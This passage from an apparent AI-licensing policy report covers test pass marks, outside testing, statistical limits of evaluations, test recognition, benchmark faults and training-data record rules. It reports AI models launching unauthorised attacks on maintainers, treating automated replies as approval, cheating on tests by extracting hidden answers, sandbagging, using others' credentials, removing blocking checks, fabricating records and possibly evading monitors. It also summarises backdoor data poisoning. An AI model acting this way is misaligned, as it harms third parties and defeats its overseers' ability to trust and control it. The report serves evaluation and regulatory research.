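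Astra attacked much less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. In the runs without that sentence, Astra asked for permission 82% of the time and always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written it.

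The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for scenarios likely to bring out this behaviour and models may behave differently when they recognise a simulation. But an attack was a failure to follow instructions even if Astra knew that the maintainer was not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

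Their experiments also show why testers cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. They simulated the July incident and edited the summary from which the models resumed work to include evidence that the target was a real person. Six of the seven models they tested frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary contained an explicit instruction not to attack.

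OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's conduct, compared with 73 for Sol. Both sets of results could be right if Astra behaves better on most tasks but worse on hard problems where every permitted approach has failed. In a licensing system, OpenAI would have an obvious reason to submit the broader test, so the regulator would need to choose at least some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

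The regulator would also need a pass mark, and each simple one has a problem. If a single attack meant failure, Astra and Sol would both fail, and so would Astra with the clearer instructions. If a new model only had to do no worse than its predecessor, Astra would fail because its rate was more than four times Sol's, but Astra's successor could pass with a rate of 25%. If the mark applied to the complete product, Astra might well pass. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not run the test with the classifiers on.

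The missing test would matter most for a decision about public release, since customers get the model with its safeguards. The results without classifiers matter more for use inside OpenAI, if staff work with versions that lack them. A regulator could reasonably set a strict limit for the complete product and a looser one for the model without safeguards, and require the developer to isolate and monitor the model if it exceeds the looser limit.

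### Outside testers, their access and their time

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, warns that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable across settings. Outsiders can reduce this problem by repeating the developer's tests and adding their own. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU Code requires developers to have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models. A developer is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption would be risky in a licensing law, because evaluators are most likely to be scarce when several developers release models at once.

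Under the Code, adequate access includes the model versions with the fewest safeguards, the model's reasoning traces, and internal technical data such as its activations (the values it computes while processing a text). UK AISI's results depended heavily on this access. Without the reasoning traces, the researchers would have seen Astra ask for permission and then attack, but they would not have seen that it had sometimes recognised the reply as automated.

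Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to promptly give its assessor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality rules, and the assessor would have to report anything that limited the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

Such access creates its own risks. The July incident happened at a government institute with specialist staff, which was testing models without some of their safeguards. The EU Code requires evaluators to follow strict security protocols, and a licensing law would need similar rules.

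Testers also need time, and the proposals differ on whether a developer must wait for them.

| Scheme | Reviewer | Time allowed | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law from 1962 | Food and Drug Administration | 180 days | Yes |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up to 90 days after opening a review | Only if later regulations said so |
| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | CAISI | A deadline in the statute | Until the evaluation ends or the deadline passes |
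| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Licensed private assessor | A report at least every six months | No |

The FRONTIER Act's shorter deadlines begin only after the assessor has reported. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, the assessor has 7 days to judge that explanation, and the government must receive the developer's full response within 30 days of the original report. A model could therefore be on sale for months before an assessment covered it. Developers are also not legally required to wait for the US government's current review under Executive Order 14409, because that review is voluntary.

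The Astra test suggests that a few weeks can make a real difference to the evidence a regulator has. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September with results from an early version of UK AISI's test. Astra had often noticed that this version was artificial, so Souly and colleagues later made the simulation more realistic, and UK AISI published the new results on 28 September. A regulator with a deadline at the start of September would have had to rely on the weaker evidence.

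### The safety case and testing again

A regulator needs test results and an explanation of why those results make the release acceptable. Developers could supply the explanation in a safety case, which UK AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

The institute has published a template for arguing that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, and an example of an argument that safeguards will prevent misuse. Which argument a developer can make depends on the test results. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra is unable to break into a company network. It would have to argue that customers cannot get the model to do so, with evidence from people who tried to defeat the classifiers. OpenAI would also have to show that sandboxes and monitoring would stop an attack in time if the model started one on its own initiative.

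Writing the argument down helps an assessor find its weak points. If the case for release depends on a classifier that blocks 99% of attacks, the assessor knows to check that figure. The assessor can also see which assumptions a later change could invalidate.

GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168. A safety case for GPT-6 Astra that relied on the cost of an attack would have been out of date for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though both models had a perfect score. A developer might reasonably repeat only the safeguard tests after changing a classifier, but it would need to repeat the ability and behaviour tests too if it gave the model new tools or trained it further.

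The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment after a substantial modification. An assessor who realised that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because the model had shown an unexpected ability, would have seven days to report the change. *Certified Safe* would also have developers check their forecasts of a model's abilities at intervals during training.

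### Four kinds of pass mark

An absolute risk limit would cap the probability of a given harm, for example at one chance in 10,000 per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. The assessor would have to estimate how often the model meets a dangerous situation, how often it then misbehaves, how often the safeguards miss it and how often the result is a catastrophe. Suppose that customers put Astra in situations like UK AISI's 100,000 times a year, and that the classifiers miss 1 attack in 100:

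100,000 × 0.292 × 0.01 = 292 attacks a year

Only the 0.292 figure comes from a test. With 1,000 such situations a year, the answer would be about three. The assessor would then have to estimate how many of those attacks would be catastrophic, with very little experience to draw on. A fixed limit is the easiest pass mark to explain to the public, but an assessor could not currently show convincingly that a frontier model had met it.

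OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The assessor measures whether the model has the dangerous ability and, if so, whether the safeguards withstand attack. Testers can do both today, although imperfectly. Someone still has to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and therefore how much risk to accept. A rule based only on abilities would treat Astra the same as an equally capable model that never attacked anyone, so the rule would also need a separate test of behaviour.

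A standard of good industry practice examines how the developer worked. An assessor would compare the developer's tests and precautions with the best methods available, without having to estimate the remaining risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) relies partly on this approach. It commits developers to recognising that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This requirement gets stricter as methods improve, without a new law. But with only a handful of frontier developers, common practice may be whatever those few companies are willing to pay for, and a developer could follow the best of it and still release a dangerous model. The Code does not rely on good practice alone. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for developers' safety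 frameworks that follows the Code and includes a separate decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

The FRONTIER Act would use a benefit-risk test, under which precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This would stop an assessor from rejecting a very useful model because of an unlikely danger. The assessor would also have to measure benefits, which none of the tests described above requires. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what existing models provide. The difference could be enormous for a model slightly better than its rivals.

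The test also has no upper limit on risk. Imagine a model that brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

0.01 × 100,000 × $10 million = $10 billion a year

The model's benefits are twice its expected loss, so it could pass a test that compares the two. But its risk would be 100 times the absolute limit of one chance in 10,000. People who would never use the model would bear much of that risk.

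A model that failed the benefit-risk test could still be released. The assessor would report the weakness and recommend corrections. If the assessor concluded that the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible suspension.

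## Are today's tests reliable enough to decide a licence?

Whatever pass mark a licensing law sets, the regulator has only test results to compare with it, and those results can understate or overstate a model's danger. The regulator may therefore approve a dangerous model, or block a safe one and deprive the public of any good it would have done.

### Too few attempts

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take humans 20 hours.

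Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Ten failures would also have left a lot of doubt. A model that succeeds with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 for p = 0.26 and n = 10. A model that can take over the network about a quarter of the time would therefore still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20.

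Suppose a regulator wants to refuse a model with a true success rate of 20% and clear one with a rate of 5%. The errors then depend on the number of attempts and on how many successes it tolerates:

| Rule | Chance of clearing the 20% model | Chance of blocking the 5% model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, refuse after any success | 11% | 40% |
| 10 attempts, refuse after two or more | 38% | 9% |
| 100 attempts, refuse after 11 or more | 0.6% | 1% |

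With ten attempts, the regulator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A hundred attempts make both rare, but only because these two models have very different failure rates. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for certifying automated control policies, notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. For a model exactly at the limit, even a large test does not give a reliable decision. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that in manufacturing, a process exactly at the limit has a roughly even chance of approval.

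Testing for rare harms takes far more trials. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 299 attempts with no successes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At the price of GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $128,000 and 30,000 runs nearly $13 million. A frontier developer could easily afford the smaller bill, but the larger one would cover only one scenario, and a regulator would want many scenarios tested.

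In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change an assessor's mind. If the assessor thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

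Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign would draw harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But if the campaign would succeed against safe models 85% of the time, five failures would be weaker evidence than that one. A regulator should therefore ask how well an attack method separates dangerous models from safe ones, as well as how often it works.

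These calculations assume that testers know which failure to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. The idea comes from ecology, where a researcher who keeps finding new species can infer that many more remain. The method calculates an upper limit on this chance after every session, and the developer stops testing when the limit is low enough. The statistical guarantee holds however often the developer checks, so checking daily and stopping after a favourable result does not invalidate it. But the method does not account for how serious new failures are, and a very rare one could still be catastrophic. It also assumes that the model behaves in testing as it would in use.

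### What the model can do and what the testers see

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected further gains beyond it, so more attempts at the same limit would not have shown the most the model could do. This is the elicitation problem again, and it makes a regulator more likely to clear a dangerous model. The range biased the results in the opposite direction, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

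A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. That increase could be chance, but the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A licence granted after the first test that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would also have covered this stronger version.

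Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be harder to correct with a bigger budget. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model could do worse on a dangerous-capability test because a person told it to, or for its own reasons, such as improving its chances of release.

### Models that recognise a test

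Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could let a model pass when it should fail. Suppose the law tolerates scheming (covert action against the developer's wishes) in up to 10% of runs, and a model schemes in 5% of test runs. If recognising the test lowers its rate by 20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of runs in ordinary use, and the regulator has cleared a model that breaks the limit. Averaging more test runs cannot reveal this gap, so the assessor has to compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks under test-like and ordinary conditions.

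Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, because the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem, though it took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. Adding one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%.

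Anthropic weakened Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a malicious request. If so, the same caution would protect it in real use.

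OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. In a test of whether a coding agent respects warnings, all six did worse than in the similar situations from real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

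This is probably because the models misread what the testers wanted. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their scores strongly. A regulator relying on the test alone could have blocked a model that heeds warnings more often in practice than in the test. The study covers only six models, matches test cases to real ones only approximately, and was carried out by OpenAI on its own products. Its results still rule out simply correcting test scores on the assumption that every model behaves better when watched.

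Assessors also cannot reliably tell when a model has recognised a test. They usually search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Claude models. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An assessor who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

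Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether methods that read a model's internal activity could fill the gap. They trained an open-weight model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They tried three families of detection methods on the activity before the sign, but none consistently beat chance at predicting whether it would appear. They consider detection easier here than in a real setting because the model relied on conspicuous clues.

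More realistic tests help with both errors. UK AISI adapted an open-source framework to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models suspected they were being tested much less often in the simulation than in the original framework. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Cheating, and tests that wear out

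METR (2026) ran into a different problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests.

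METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because they were METR's only data on several long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

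If the law set stricter conditions above 40 hours, the scoring rule would determine whether they applied. Counting every cheat as a failure could hide real ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting every cheat as a success credits it with work it did not do. Although METR considers none of the three figures robust, it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on long-term trends and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but a regulator that reached it the same way would be relying partly on evidence from the applicant.

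Tests also become less useful as models improve. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. The institute expected that its undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Even on Zero Energy, a better-defended range, success rates no longer separate GPT-6 Astra from its successor. Once every new model gets full marks, a rule that refuses any model able to finish the range blocks them all, including those with good safeguards. If the rule is instead that a model must be no more capable than its predecessor, every model passes because the test can no longer detect an improvement.

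Some tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and OpenAI used it to track capabilities under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic checks required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct work. The 82 faulty problems are about a sixth of the full set, enough to make a very capable model look noticeably weaker than it is.

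The benchmark could also overstate a model's ability. For some tasks, every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem, evidently because they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some checks rejected correct answers, while others could accept incomplete ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds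 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These benchmarks measure ordinary programming, but dangerous-capability tests can have the same faults. If a regulator keeps its test scenarios secret to stop developers from training on them, fewer outsiders would find those faults, so the regulator would need to pay for independent audits.

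### From test scores to real harm

Even a perfectly built test may measure the wrong thing. Frontier models outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such scores predict what beginners achieve in a laboratory with a model's help.

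Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and were given only the goals, not instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

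Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

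A regulator that had relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated how much these models could help a beginner. Participants struggled to get good answers from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial could not have justified clearing the models either. If the law forbade releasing a model that doubled beginners' success, the result would neither show a breach nor rule one out, because the interval includes a doubling. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The models tested are also more than a year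 old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since users get better at prompting and newer tools make fewer errors. An eight-week trial takes months to analyse, so developers may have replaced the models by the time the results are ready.

### Deciding on imperfect tests

Regulators in other fields also have to decide with incomplete evidence. Kaur recounts that drug regulators at first took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide showed otherwise. They kept using trials but began to require that each be large enough to support its claim and that its analysis be registered in advance. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to state, before testing, the lowest rate of harm the test could detect. The comparison is limited because an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested.

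The regulator would also have to decide how much worse one error is than the other. If clearing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much damage as blocking a safe one, it should refuse whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Few of the tests above could bring an assessor's doubt below 1%, so a strict choice between yes and no would block nearly every frontier model. The remedies that other regulators use make the choice less stark:

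| Remedy | Effect on clearing a dangerous model | Effect on blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Makes it less likely | Makes it more likely |
| Approval with extra safeguards | Reduces the harm if the safeguards hold | Replaces a refusal with a cheaper burden |
| Staged release | Limits the harm if the release is reversible | Lets some customers use the model sooner |
| Monitoring | Shortens the harm, but may miss a sudden disaster | Helps only if somebody is already using the model |

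A safety margin sets the legal limit below the level of ability that the regulator considers dangerous. This works for a test that consistently understates ability, such as one with a small token budget, because the tester can estimate how much higher the score would go with a larger budget. It works poorly for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because studies disagree even on whether it raises or lowers scores.

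OpenAI already uses extra safeguards instead of withholding a model. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treats all three models in that family, including the smallest and cheapest, as highly capable in cyber and in biology and chemistry, and applies protections suited to each. If the smallest model is less dangerous than OpenAI assumes, customers face some needless restrictions but still get the model.

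Staged release can supply the large number of trials that laboratory tests lack. If the first customers ran 30,000 monitored sessions without an incident, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the incident rate was below 1 in 10,000, provided that later use resembled theirs. That assumption is reasonable for a model's own behaviour, such as ignoring a warning. It fails for misuse, because carefully chosen customers do not try to build weapons. Staged release also doesn't work for models whose weights are published.

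Monitoring covers real use, so it avoids many of the problems with artificial tests. OpenAI combines it with fixed tests and with AI agents that search for misconduct. According to Infobae, those agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a fault exists but can't measure how often it occurs, and a search that finds nothing may have missed well-hidden faults.

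METR took some comfort from Sol's misbehaviour because it was easy to see. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade the monitors. METR believes that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish such a model from one that is really safer, and that an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to try.

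## What would a developer have to record about its training data?

Testing a finished model can reveal only the problems that testers thought to look for. An assessor who could also see what the model was trained on might find problems the tests missed. A licensing law could therefore require developers to record the provenance of their training data: where they got it, on what terms, and how they changed it before training.

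### What the record contains and why

The record would have an entry for each source, such as a website, a purchased archive or a public dataset. Each entry would list the date of collection, the licence or other terms of use, any personal data in the source, and the filters the developer applied. For synthetic data, which an AI model generates, the entry would also identify the model. The developer would log any later changes to the data and the stage of training in which it used the data.

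A regulator could use such records for four purposes, which need different amounts of detail. For copyright and privacy, a list of websites and datasets may be enough, because a novelist or a patient mainly wants to know whether the developer copied their books or medical details. To detect tampering, the regulator needs the exact documents, since an attacker may have altered only a few. To confirm that a developer removed hazardous knowledge, an assessor needs the filter and a sample of what it took out. To keep test questions out of training, someone has to search the whole dataset for them. If the search isn't thorough, models can memorise the solutions, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

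### Detecting tampering

Anyone who can publish text on the web may be able to get it into a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker would need to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to their training data. Each document combined a passage of ordinary text with the trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish.

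The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, large models may be easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places.

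The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned the model Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study shows that a regulator cannot ignore a tampered source just because it is a tiny share of the training data, but it does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model sabotage its users. Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic safety training, and in one of its experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

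Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. Once somebody suspected one, a developer with good records could search its data for the trigger phrase, trace it to a source and check which other models had learned from that source. The date of collection matters too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Volunteers may soon correct the live pages, but a developer that copied them before then would still have the altered text.

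### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also control what a model learns by leaving material out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A simple program flagged every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats.

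The strictest version removed every document the program flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller set for the final stage. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared some, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The second program used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

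The filtered models performed much worse than an unfiltered model on the target subject and equally well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this training, while earlier safeguards that developers add after pre-training typically fail within a few hundred steps. This resistance would be particularly useful for a model with published weights.

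The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous subjects when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with a search tool might look up what it had never learned. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied passages. The researchers measured knowledge with exam-style questions, on models far smaller than frontier ones, and did not test whether anybody could use the models to make a weapon.

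Even so, the results are strong enough for a regulator to want to know how a developer filters its data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, "we filter hazardous content" could describe either the strict program in this study or one that removes almost nothing.

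### What the EU, California and China require

The European Union divides the record into a public part and a confidential one. Before offering a general-purpose model in the EU, a developer must publish a summary based on the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The summary identifies the developer and the model, and gives the types of data and their overall size. It also lists the main public datasets and the largest 10% of the internet domains the developer scraped, measured by the amount of content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes this as a "common minimal baseline". Because smaller domains can be left out, the owner of a small blog might not be able to find out whether a developer had scraped it, though a national newspaper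 probably could.

The confidential part covers methods in more detail. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, developers must document how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered their data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires only a public record. It covers generative AI available to Californians, so it applies to many companies that are far from the frontier. The central duty, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), is to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. These topics include where the data came from, when it was collected and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California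 AI training data transparency law* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law, AB 2013. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page that favours the law, says that xAI claims trade-secret protection for material it obtained from others, including their personal data and copyrighted works. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the lawsuit also relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The judge did not rule that the law is constitutional, as Mondaq notes.

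xAI appealed. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports the state's reply in July, which was that the law regulates only commercial speech and gives consumers facts they need to choose between models. In late July 2026 the law remained in force, and CAIDP expected a decision on the appeal later in the year.

Chinese standards go furthest in checking the data itself. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) introduced most of the rules in February 2024. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard of the same title (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the procedure companies use to file public AI services with the authorities.

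Under both documents, a developer must check a sample from each source before collecting data from it, and check the data again after collecting it. If more than 5% of the content in a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. That term covers 29 kinds of content, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. The list doesn't specifically mention knowledge of how to make weapons, so a dataset could pass these checks and still contain the material that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

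Developers must also keep evidence of where data came from. They need licences for open-source data, contracts and suppliers' assurances for purchased data, and collection records for anything they gathered themselves. The 2024 document required developers to have records of users' permission before training on what those users typed. The 2025 standard only says that developers "should" have such records, although its assessment method still includes a check for them.

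That method appears in an appendix marked "for reference". An assessor takes at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself and checks that each has a timestamp and a source. For each type of data, such as text or images, people review at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be free of prohibited content. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of what it checks must pass. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

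| | EU public summary | EU confidential documentation | California AB 2013 | China GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Everyone | AI Office, on request | Everyone | Assessor; authorities during filing |
| Sources | Main datasets, largest 10% of scraped domains | Origin of data and selection methods | Sources or owners of datasets | Records for each source |
| Dates | Collection periods | Not a separate item | Collection period and first use | Timestamp for each collected item |
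| Terms of use | Use of licensed data, respect for opt-outs | How the developer obtained the data | Whether copyrighted, bought or licensed | Licences, contracts and permissions |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | Cleaning and filtering methods | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Filtering of all data, with pass rates |
| Personal data | Use of customers' data | Not a separate item | Whether included | Consent of each person |
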